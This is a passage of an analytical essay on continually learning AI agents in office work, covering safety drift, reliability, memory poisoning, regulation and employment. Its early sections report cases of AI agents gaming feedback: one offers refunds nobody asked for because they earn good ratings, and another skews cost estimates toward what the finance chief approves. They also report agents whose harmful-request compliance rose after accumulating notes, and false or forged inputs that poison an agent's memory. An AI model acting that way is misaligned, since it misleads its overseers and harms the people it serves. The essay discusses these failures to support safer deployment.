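A test on 60 past reconciliations measures the agent as it was on the day of the test. An agent that keeps learning will have different notes or weights a few weeks later, and may behave differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a test result can be genuine and still no longer apply. For example, a result for version 17 of an agent's harness may not describe version 18, which now does the work.

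An employer can test the agent again after each important change, decide in advance what it may change, or reduce its authority until there is new evidence, for example by having it suggest entries for a person to approve instead of posting them itself. Such precautions make sense for a lesson that could do damage, such as a new rule about suppliers' bank details, but not for one that is unlikely to, such as a note that the head of sales prefers the phone.

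### How harmless lessons can make an agent less safe

An agent can become less safe even when everything it has learned is true. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with frozen weights. The agents did ordinary tasks on websites, saved notes on how they had done them, and then received harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17 percent of these requests without its notes and 23 percent with them, while GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 50 percent. All seven models became less safe, and they did not recover in longer runs. In a control experiment, adding instructions of the same length as the notes left Claude's rate at 17 percent, so the content of the notes caused the increase.

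The notes described how to get things done but never when to stop, which made the agents more likely to act. Adding notes about refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect in a programming agent. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4 percent after it had collected strategies from ordinary programming problems. They also describe a customer service agent that learns that refunds earn good ratings and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains that such habits form because the agent stores what earned good feedback and reuses it in situations that look similar. An accounting agent might notice that the finance chief never questions cost estimates that match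 the budget, and its estimates would drift towards the budget.

These models are at least a year old, and few people will ask an accounting agent for harmful code. But an agent closing the books also needs to know when to stop, for instance to hold a payment when an invoice looks wrong.

### Notes, scheduled updates and continuous updates

The methods of learning differ in how easily a company can inspect a change and reverse it.

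| How the agent learns | Inspecting a change | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights and readable notes | A person can read each note and see when it changed | Delete the note or restore last week's notes |
| Scheduled weight updates | Nobody can read the lesson in the weights, but testers can compare the old and new versions on the same cases | Return to the old version and lose everything learned since |
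| Continuous weight updates | The agent may change again before a test is finished | Return to the last saved version, often without knowing which lesson caused the fault |

Notes are the easiest to control, but Zhao and colleagues' results show that the company has to test what the agent does with them as well as read them. Each note in their study was harmless by itself, so a reviewer could have approved them all.

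Weight updates need broader tests. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that retraining a whole model overwrites every weight, so any of its behaviour may change. It recommends fully testing the retrained model against a fixed record of its earlier behaviour and keeping the old version. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model that keeps learning could lose its safety training by accident, or because a malicious user feeds it bad data.

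Small tests can miss small declines in accuracy. Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, enough to make it more expensive than the accountant in the earlier cost example. The company tests 80 entries every Friday and investigates if it finds two or more errors. Each week, the test would have a 30 percent chance of missing the rise and, if nothing had changed, a 19 percent chance of raising a false alarm. With 400 entries and a threshold of eight errors, the chance of missing the rise falls to about 9 percent and the chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent. A company can run a test of that size before a monthly update, but it would struggle to run one every night for an agent whose weights change nightly.

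Restoring an old version of the agent does not correct the entries it has already made in the ledger. If the agent learned a bad rule on the 3rd and somebody noticed on the 20th, the accountant has to find every entry made in between. The harness should therefore record which version of the agent made each entry.

### Being right every time

Even an agent that never changes can give different answers to the same question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86 percent. They scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to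 answer every question but did not do so consistently.

The researchers only used questions that at least one model had already failed, so these rates are probably worse than they would be for ordinary office questions. Vision errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which matters more for scanned invoices than for ledger entries. But each question required only one answer, while an agent at work takes many steps and can make a mistake at any of them.

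As in the earlier example of a 20-step close, small error rates add up over many steps unless something catches the errors. If n is the number of steps, ε the chance of an error at each, and c the share of errors that somebody or something catches and repairs, the chance of finishing with no errors is

$$P = \left(1 - \varepsilon(1-c)\right)^n$$

If the agent has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each of the close's 3,000 bank lines right and nothing catches its errors, every line will be right in only 5 percent of months. If a check catches and repairs 95 percent of the errors, that rises to 86 percent. A long process can therefore be reliable even if its steps sometimes fail, as long as most mistakes are caught and repaired before the end.

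Comparing totals is one way to check for errors, but it would miss a payment credited to the wrong customer. A second check that catches 95 percent of the remaining errors would raise the share of months without errors from 86 percent to 99 percent. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the share stays at 86 percent.

The same problem limits how much it helps to have an agent do the work three times and take the majority answer. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered 226 questions about satellite images and land records three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right answer 88.8 percent of the time. Taking its majority answer would have raised this to only 89.8 percent, because most of its wrong answers came from 20 questions that it got wrong every time. If its errors had been independent, the majority answer would have been right 96.5 percent of the time.

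It would help more if the agent could flag its likely errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this ability as a separate part of reliability, alongside consistency and coping with unusual conditions, and finds that more capable models are not automatically more reliable. If the agent marked 5 percent of the bank lines as doubtful, and those included nearly all of its errors, the accountant could check 150 lines instead of 3,000.

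### False lessons that stay in memory

A false statement in an email can mislead any worker once, but if an agent stores it as a fact, it can affect the agent's work in every later month. The statement may be a colleague's mistake or a forger's attempt to redirect a supplier's payments. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that contaminated memories and biased user feedback both made agents less safe, and that the agents behaved much more safely when the researchers removed the memory.

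People also remember false things, but an accountant usually recalls who told them something and doubts it if that person turns out to be unreliable. An agent can do the same if its notes include their sources. The company can also forbid some sources from creating certain kinds of memory. For example, an incoming invoice might add a record of what the supplier charged but never change the supplier's bank details. A person would confirm any change to those by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. Routine facts could expire unless somebody confirms them, but this would delete good lessons that are rarely needed, such as how to handle the year-end close.

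### Keeping one client's lessons from another

An agent that learns from confidential work can reveal what it learned without quoting a document. Suppose an accounting firm's agent learns from one client's books that a large retailer has stopped paying its suppliers. If it then raises another client's allowance for unpaid bills from that retailer, it has used the first client's confidential information. Within a company, an agent that learned salaries from the payroll department could draw on them when preparing a budget for a sales manager.

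Keeping separate notes for each client largely prevents one client's information from reaching another's work, since the harness can block access to the first client's notes while the system works for the second. If the lessons are stored in the model's weights, each client needs its own adapter, which gives up the savings from teaching all copies at once. A firm could share general lessons, such as how to spot a duplicate invoice, after a person has checked that they contain nothing about a particular client.

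The business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud offered in 2025 barred them from training their models on a customer's data unless the customer agreed. Such terms protect customers but make it harder to carry out Patel's idea that copies at thousands of companies could merge what they learn. Each company would have to consent, and might want to be paid. The terms do not stop a company's own agent from carrying lessons between departments, so the company has to control that itself.

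### Who signs and who is liable

The finance chief still has to answer for the accounts. The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed on a US stock exchange must personally certify them. A private company with 300 staff has no such duty, but its lenders and the tax authority will hold the company and its directors responsible. An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or take away its licence.

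Whether the company can recover a loss from the agent's provider depends mostly on their contract. Learning makes such disputes harder because the provider can blame a bad habit on the accountant's corrections, while the company blames the way the agent learned from them. Dated copies of the notes, the corrections and the model version would help settle these disputes. Without them, the finance chief would also have trouble explaining to an auditor why the agent treated the same cost differently in March and June.

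### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have already had to deal with products that learn after approval. The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An agent that ranks job applicants would be in this group, but one that closes a company's books probably would not. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

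In the EU, a high-risk AI system must pass an assessment before it goes on sale, and a substantially modified system counts as a new one that must be assessed again. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes that result from a system's continued learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and they were covered in the first assessment.

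It is still unclear when a change to an AI system requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring software on the past year's applications, which may slightly change how the software treats different groups of people. In another example, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Either change might or might not require a new assessment, depending partly on how broadly the provider wrote the first one. A company that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's legal duties. The rules fit general-purpose agents badly because nobody has assessed them for one stated purpose, so there is no baseline for judging later changes.

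US rules for medical devices are more detailed. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that manufacturers describe the planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. Once the FDA approves the plan, a manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

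The earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that such a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, each linked to its own test. It also says the device must keep its intended use. The FDA will consider automatic updates, but suggests setting limits on them. A change outside the plan, or one made without the planned tests, will probably need a new application.

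*Update Opacity* (2026) suggests that organisations could adopt the EU's approach voluntarily for systems the law does not cover. For the monthly close, a plan that borrows from both sets of rules might look like this:

| Change | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Moving the freight estimate by up to 20 percent from its three-month average | Nothing, but the agent records the reason |
| A new procedure for matching a customer's payments | It passes a test on the last 12 closes |
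| A new model version | It passes the full test, and the agent only suggests entries for one month |
| A supplier's bank details, or a higher payment limit | A named person approves it |

This works well for changes that people can foresee. But much of the value of learning on the job comes from lessons nobody planned, such as what the warehouse staff mean by "nearly done". If the plan allows only listed changes, the agent can't use such a lesson until a person approves it, but a plan that allows any useful lesson hardly limits the agent. A company can partly solve this problem by limiting what the agent may do and leaving it freer in what it may learn.

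### Trusting an agent by degrees

Some people expect that a lack of trust will still limit the use of agents however capable they become, because a company cannot fully check a system that keeps changing or punish it for carelessness. A good reply is that employers cannot fully check people either. They give a new accountant small tasks, then larger ones, and audit the work. But each of these methods works differently for an agent.

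Probation assumes that a worker who performed well in the spring will be much the same in the autumn. That is a fair assumption about most accountants, who also want to keep their jobs and reputations. An agent that keeps learning may change, so its good record may belong to an earlier version. But a company can test an agent in ways no employee would accept, such as making it repeat last year's accounting closes overnight with errors planted in the invoices. Probation for an agent should therefore consist of repeated tests and at least partly restart after a major change.

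Of the controls companies already use, limits on authority carry over best to a system that keeps learning. Software can stop an agent from paying more than $10,000, whatever it has learned, as long as the agent cannot change the limit. The company also has to limit the total paid by all copies of the agent, because a thousand copies could each wrongly pay $10,000 in the same minute and lose $10 million.

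Audits are harder to carry over, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Suppose an accounting firm with 100 clients has a 1 percent chance each month of misreading a new rule in any one client's accounts. If separate accountants make these mistakes independently, about one client a month gets wrong accounts. If one agent does all the work and its copies share every mistake, the average is the same, but in most months nothing goes wrong. Over a year, though, there is an 11 percent chance that all 100 clients get wrong accounts in the same month. The firm would learn little about that risk from six months without errors. Accountants share some mistakes too, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same office manual, but they don't share all of them.

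Copies that share faults are easier to audit in one way, since a firm that finds a fault in one copy knows where to look in the others. The auditor should be a person or at least a different model. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), two runs of the same model gave different answers 13 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for two different models. These were survey questions about beliefs, so the results are only indirect evidence about accounting. *CogGym* (2026), which compared models' judgements with people's, found that two leading models struggled with the same experiments, so a second model would probably miss some of the first one's errors too.

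A firm with 100 clients can also give each new lesson or model version to five of them a month before the rest. Somebody would then have a month to notice a mistake before it reached the other 95, but those clients would also wait a month for every improvement.

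## Fitting an agent into a company

An employer that gives an agent little authority still has to give it a lot of access, because an agent learns only from what it can see. A new accountant gets most of this without anyone planning it, through a login on the first morning, colleagues within earshot, and a manager who criticizes the first report. Somebody has to arrange each of these for an agent.

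### What an agent needs before it can learn

The accountant who closes the books works in the ledger, the bank's website, payroll, email and a few of other people's spreadsheets. Companies usually create logins for named employees, and some older programs offer no other kind. For security reasons, an IT department may send the agent a weekly copy of the ledger and nothing else. The agent then does well until it reaches a step that needs a system it can't access. It estimates freight from last month's bill because it can't open the dispatcher's spreadsheet, and the finance chief concludes that it has poor judgement. The chief could find the real cause in a log of every file and system the agent tried and failed to open.

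Old records are also a difficulty, because companies tend to keep decisions and lose the reasons for them. The ledger contains the old difference of $1,140, but the auditors' reason for accepting it may be in a former employee's inbox. An agent working from such records gets the usual entries right but the exceptions wrong, or its answers depend on which outdated policy it finds first.

Google's programmers gave an agent far better records than most offices have. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how they left it for 11 hours to speed up existing software, with written rules to follow and nearly 17,000 automatic tests of the code. In one part of the program, its changes cut preparation time by about 40 percent in long sessions, but the programmers accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four. An accounting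 department rarely has any automatic tests beyond comparing totals.

Some of what the accountant knows comes from meetings and conversations. Few companies record all their meetings, and nobody records what the warehouse manager says on the way to the car park. An agent without access to these conversations will be a few days behind. For example, it might report an overspend as unexplained when the management team discussed it on Monday. Companies whose staff work remotely have less of this problem because more of their conversations are already in writing.

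The agent also needs somebody to answer its questions. A new employee usually has a colleague who does this, but companies often give an agent to a whole department without making anyone responsible for it. Its questions wait in a queue, or it stops asking and guesses. Answering takes little time if the agent asks well. Thirty questions per close, at four minutes each, take the accountant two hours and cost $134.

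Finally, the agent has to find out how its work turned out. Managers often correct a report in their own copy and send it on, so the agent never sees the correction and repeats the mistake every month. The finance chief could avoid this by correcting the file the agent reads and adding a line of explanation. The explanation matters because models in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues learned far less from a right answer alone.

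### Whether reorganisation sets the pace

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect obstacles within companies to slow the adoption of AI for a long time. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly. It distinguishes AI methods, such as a new model, from the applications people build with them and from adoption, in which people and companies change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes years. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

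When factories first adopted electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and used it to drive the same shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations. By then factories had given each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and changed how they hired and trained people. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues later found that computers similarly brought the largest gains to companies that also reorganised.

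AI adoption shows signs of the same pattern. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 55 percent of the companies doing best with AI reported fundamentally redesigning their work, compared with 20 percent of the others. This is only a correlation. Well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and using AI, and a company that has already gained from AI has more reason to redesign.

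Patel's reply, that a skilled immigrant starts work in a new economy at once, is a stronger answer to the electric motor comparison than it first appears. Factories had to rearrange their machines because motors worked differently from steam engines. An AI system that learned like an employee would use the email, chat and accounting software that employees already use, so the company could keep its existing setup. The first motors also replaced only the source of power, which was a small part of a factory's costs. Salaries are the largest cost in most offices, so an AI system that replaced an employee could pay for itself without any redesign.

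Both sides may be right, but about different gains. Suppose the close takes five working days, and the accountant spends three of them waiting for the warehouse, the sales team and the bank. An agent that did the accountant's part instantly would still need three days to finish. The company would save the accountant's hours immediately, but it would get its accounts in less than three days only if other departments changed how they work. The strong form of the claim about replacing knowledge workers depends only on saving those hours.

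A fair test of the dispute would put a qualified person in the agent's position. For example, a company could hire a remote accountant for six weeks and give them exactly the agent's logins, files and contacts, with no meetings or phone. If the accountant becomes useful and the agent doesn't, the problem is the agent. If both fail, the problem is how the company has arranged the work, and a better model would not help much. I expect the accountant would do worse than many companies think.

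Researchers could also test the two views by giving the same agent to 200 companies and helping a random half of them to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that most of the gain would appear in that half. Patel's implies that both halves would gain about equally, and that a later agent that learned better would increase the gains in both within weeks.

### Field trials of AI in companies

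The closest field evidence on company context comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant had learned from the company's past conversations. According to Frontier, it raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15 percent on average, mostly because less experienced workers improved. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

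So an AI system can absorb what good workers in one company know and pass it on to beginners. But support work is unusually easy to learn from, because every conversation leaves a complete written record and a result, and a large company has thousands of conversations a day. The support workers also kept their jobs and chose what to send, so this example supports only the weak form of the claim.

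*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a larger experiment on general office work, covering 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of them received Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meetings, for six months. People who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no wider shift in the tasks people did.

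The saving was probably real, since a companion analysis of over 6,000 workers, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that those with the assistant replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster. They did not clearly spend less time in meetings. The paper suggests that better summaries may make meetings more useful, which can lead people to hold more of them.

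Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this result, since individual tools changed little while the firms stayed as they were, but the experiment wasn't designed to test their explanation. It gave the assistant to randomly chosen individuals, so users worked beside people who didn't have it, and no team could reorganise around it. Patel would also have predicted this result, because Copilot in 2023 and 2024 was a writing and search aid that did not learn anyone's job.

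Frontier describes two smaller experiments that bear more directly on replacing people. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did as well on product-innovation problems as pairs without it, which suggests that a company could sometimes use one person where it used two. In a study of 758 consultants, those with AI finished tasks suited to it about 25 percent faster, but were less likely to solve a task that the researchers had chosen because AI was bad at it. A company that wants to halve its teams therefore needs to know whether AI is good at the tasks those teams do.

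*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance in patent drafting for three months. Whether AI enhances or erodes expertise matters for agents too, because a company needs people who know enough to answer an agent's questions and notice its mistakes. All these trials gave AI to people who kept their roles, so none measured whether an AI system learned in a role of its own.

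### Flat profits outside the technology giants

If AI were already replacing many workers, companies' results might show it. In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared the seven largest technology companies with the other 493 in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. His note, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, put the financial payoff from AI at zero for companies outside the technology sector. Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026) reports profit margins of close to 10 percent at the 493 and nearly 30 percent at the seven. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, adds that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at the 493 was also flat.

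The gap between 10 and 30 percent is weak evidence, since the seven were very profitable before they sold much AI. Flat margins are also weak evidence, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. Revenue per worker is a better measure, because it would rise if a company did the same business with fewer people, unless its prices fell.

Even that measure would miss a good deal. Suppose support workers are 5 percent of a company's staff and AI raises their output by 15 percent, as in Brynjolfsson's study. If all staff contribute equally, output per worker across the company rises by only 0.75 percent, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Saving two hours on email doesn't raise revenue if people spend the time on other email. Slok's figures do rule out large savings at most big companies so far, but we can't tell from them whether the companies failed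 to reorganise or the AI failed to learn.

### AI laboratories as a favourable case

The companies that build AI should find it easiest to fit agents in. Their work is on computers and mostly in writing, programs can test much of it, and their staff know how agents fail. They also spend freely on agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, which would pay for 343 hours of the accountant's work.

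OpenAI's agents still do some jobs much better than others. According to Udinmwen, they finish 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but fail 75 percent of complex programming tasks in inference (running finished models). OpenAI says humans are still central to the work.

Reports on two other laboratories seem to disagree about how much difference agents make. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. Agents had automated some parts, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

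Google's 88 percent is the share of changes that involved a person, however much or little of the work that person did. Suppose programmers used to spend five hours on each of 100 changes. If the 88 that still involve a person take them five hours each, they save only 12 percent of their time. If those 88 now take half an hour each, they save 91 percent. The figure is 88 percent in both cases, so we can't tell from it how many programmers Google needs.

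Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They compared how fast the company's models improved on an index of benchmark scores before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

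If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. That is a large effect for agents that mostly do not learn on the job. But the estimate of the speedup is uncertain, because other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

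The difference between the two companies may be real, since Anthropic may use agents better or have better ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the index includes models that Anthropic has not released. An outsider looking only at public models could reasonably have missed the acceleration.

METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw signs that this might come soon. Agents there have good records, full access and plenty of people who want them to succeed, so poor integration can explain little of this remaining gap. This is the most useful finding for other employers because it counts against the view that reorganisation is the only thing holding agents back.

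It also suggests that large effects may not require an agent that learns like an employee. Linford reports that the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. This doesn't prove that agents replaced the juniors, since the share would also fall if Anthropic hired a larger number of senior people. But it fits Furman's picture, in which a few experienced people supply the context for many agents.

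### Why workers may keep what they know to themselves

Anthropic's researchers have little reason to hide their knowledge from Claude, but accountants whose employer wants an agent to take over closing the books have a very good reason to hide theirs, because they could lose their jobs.

In April 2026, Meta installed software that recorded its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train AI systems. The company was cutting about 10 percent of its staff at the time, and many employees thought they were training their replacements. More than 1,600 signed a petition against the program, and by June Meta had scaled it back. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses this episode to introduce a model of the problem.

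A worker in their model can slack off, cooperate with the training, or do the job well while making sure the AI learns nothing from it. The accountant could keep the AI from learning by phoning the dispatcher instead of emailing, or by correcting the freight estimate without explaining why. The accounts would still be right, so the company would have trouble noticing. Gans and Landry cite a survey in which 91 percent of full-time US workers named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records. The share who would do it may be much smaller.

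The model starts from the idea that people work hard partly because they don't want to lose a job that is worth something to them. Let c be the monthly cost to the worker of making an effort and λ the monthly rate at which the company catches people who slack off. The job then has to be worth at least c/λ more to the worker than losing it. If the AI is learning from the worker and finishes at a monthly rate μ, the job has to be worth more:

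$$V = \frac{c}{\lambda - \mu}$$

Dismissal is a weaker threat to a worker whose job will end anyway once the AI's training succeeds. Slacking off even makes the job last longer, because the AI learns nothing from it.

Suppose the accountant's effort costs $4,000 a month and the company takes two months on average to catch somebody slacking, so λ is 0.5. Without AI, keeping the job must be worth $8,000 more to the accountant than losing it. If training the agent takes ten months on average, μ is 0.1 and the figure rises to $10,000. If it takes four months, the figure is $16,000. The company has to pay the accountant more to train the agent faster, and the accountant is better off than they would be without the agent, even though it will end their job.

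A second limit is that workers may withhold what they know. An accountant who gets only wages will do so if the agent's training would finish before the company noticed the withholding. If the company needs 20 months on average to notice missing explanations, it cannot count on the accountant's help to train an agent in ten months. Gans and Landry conclude that companies may deliberately train their systems more slowly than the technology allows. Some may decide not to hire anyone at the higher wage, so a job can disappear even if no AI has learned it.

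One proposal is to promise the accountant a bonus when training is complete. In the example, $8,000 would be enough, because it makes up for what the accountant loses when the job ends. The accountant then has no reason to withhold anything, and the company can train the agent as fast as it likes without raising wages. But the accountant has to believe the promise, and once the agent can do the job, the company can save money by claiming that the agent learned from somebody else.

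*Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (Nordqvist, 2026) is a theory paper and does not measure how often employees resist. Its model also fits continual learning imperfectly because it assumes that training is complete at some point. An agent that keeps learning has no such point, and the company may need the accountant again when the software changes. The company and the accountant could instead agree on a test for when training counts as complete, such as the finance chief accepting three closes in a row without changes.

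The bonus is small next to the accountant's $120,000 a year, but many companies won't offer one. This can skew a test of whether agents can learn. In the six-week trial described earlier, the accountant corrects the agent and writes the guide for the third copy. If the accountant expects to lose the job, all three copies may do badly, and the company will blame the AI. It could check whether the accountant was the cause by having somebody with nothing to lose, such as an accountant about to retire, explain the same corrections to another copy.

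## From one role to the whole white-collar workforce

Even if an agent overcomes all these obstacles, the accountants may keep their jobs, because automating most of a job does not necessarily eliminate it. The effect on employment depends on how much human work each close, report or contract still needs, and on how many more of them customers buy when the price falls.

### The limit set by the last human step

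Suppose the 60-hour close consists of ten steps of six hours each, and an agent takes over nine of them without any help. The accountant now spends six hours on each company and can close the books of ten companies in the time that one used to take. No improvement in the agent's nine steps can make that eleven. If s is the share of the labour that agents take over, output per worker can rise at most by a factor of

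$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Automating half of the work doubles output per worker, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it again, the same proportional gain as automating the first half. Automating an hour of the last few tasks therefore raises output far more than automating an hour of the earlier ones, and those last tasks often depend on company context.

The tenfold rise also assumes that nobody checks the agent's work. If reviewing the nine automated steps takes 27 percent of the time that doing them used to take, as in GDPval, each close still takes an accountant almost 21 hours, and output per accountant rises 2.9-fold.

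Some economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks are poor substitutes for each other, which holds back growth. For example, very cheap bookkeeping does not make up for a slow finance chief. Davidson and colleagues reply with a model in which growth can become explosive despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The two sides disagree mainly about how long each bottleneck lasts.

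An employer also has little reason to keep a human step that doesn't improve the result. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), more than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks, some with one of 13 AI models and some without. On the self-contained tasks, experts gave people working alone an average grade of 3.5 out of 7 and people with AI 4.3. The best models working alone scored above 6. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. These tasks took 20 to 60 minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular company, so the professionals could not contribute the company knowledge that an experienced employee would.

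### How demand changes the number of jobs

If accountants become twice as productive, companies need half as many only if they buy the same amount of accounting. Suppose agents take over a share s of the labour at negligible cost and prices fall in proportion, to 1 − s of their old level. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly customers respond. At an elasticity of 1, they buy just enough more to keep their total spending the same. If e is constant, the quantity they buy rises to (1 − s)^(−e) of its old level. Each unit needs only 1 − s as much labour as before, so employment becomes

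$$(1-s)\times(1-s)^{-e} = (1-s)^{1-e}$$

| Share of labour automated | Jobs left at e = 0.5 | Jobs left at e = 1 | Jobs left at e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 100% | 141% |
| 90% | 32% | 100% | 316% |

The same technology can therefore remove two thirds of the jobs in one occupation and triple them in another.

In some ways, the formula overstates how many jobs would remain. It treats labour as the only cost, but customers also pay for offices, software and profit. If labour makes up 60 percent of the price, automating half of it lowers the price by only 30 percent. An elasticity of 1 then leaves 71 percent of the jobs, and keeping all of them requires an elasticity of about 1.9. If companies keep all the savings instead of cutting prices, half of the jobs disappear. The formula also assumes that wages, quality and customers' incomes stay the same, and that demand responds to the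 tenth price cut as strongly as to the first.

For the monthly close, e is near zero, because a company wants 12 closes a year at almost any price. Overall demand for accounting is probably more elastic. A finance chief might want a new forecast every week, and small firms that now keep only receipts might buy proper accounts. The dispute over White House economists is also partly about e, since Furman took the amount of research as fixed, while Casey Mulligan had seen demand for it grow.

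One employer's experience is a poor guide to e. An accounting firm that halves its prices may win so many clients from rivals that it hires more accountants, even as the number of accountants in the country falls.

### When no human step remains

The formula fails at s = 1, the case the strong form of the claim describes. At an elasticity of 1.5, it predicts more and more jobs as s approaches 1, because the price approaches zero and demand grows without limit. But at s = 1 each unit needs no labour, so there are no jobs however much people buy.

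A small change makes the result more realistic. Suppose the agent costs a tenth as much as the labour it replaces, so the price can never fall below a tenth of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then changes like this:

| Share of labour automated | Jobs left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 123% |
| 80% | 135% |
| 90% | 121% |
| 95% | 91% |
| 99% | 28% |
| 100% | 0% |

As more of an occupation's tasks are automated, employment grows for most of the process and then collapses. An occupation that is hiring may therefore be safe, or it may already have 80 percent of its tasks automated and be close to the collapse. In the second case, an agent that learned the last few context-heavy tasks would do more damage to employment than all the earlier automation.

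Large job losses do not require full automation, though. Suppose agents can fill 10 percent of white-collar roles completely, do half of the work in another 60 percent and do nothing in the rest. By the first formula, white-collar employment falls by 28 percent if e is 0.5, falls by 10 percent if e is 1, and rises by 15 percent if e is 1.5. When e is 0.5, roles where agents do half of the work account for 18 of the 28 points. The 28 percent fall is more than the 25 percent that Patel took as a ceiling for AI that cannot learn on the job.

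### What the economic models assume

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. It relies on a theorem that a saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving times that part's share of the economy. Acemoglu multiplied four numbers:

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007$$

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years, based on the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those that would be profitable to automate in that time, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the cost. He also expected gains to shrink as AI moved from easily learned tasks to harder ones, as *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) explains.

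Newer evidence has made most of these inputs out of date. The 27 percent came from early studies of call-centre work and writing. In the experiment with 500 professionals, AI raised earnings per minute by 81 percent. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* projects that this increase will reach 175 percent by the middle of the decade it covers. The paper puts that figure into Acemoglu's formula and gets a gain of about 20 percent.

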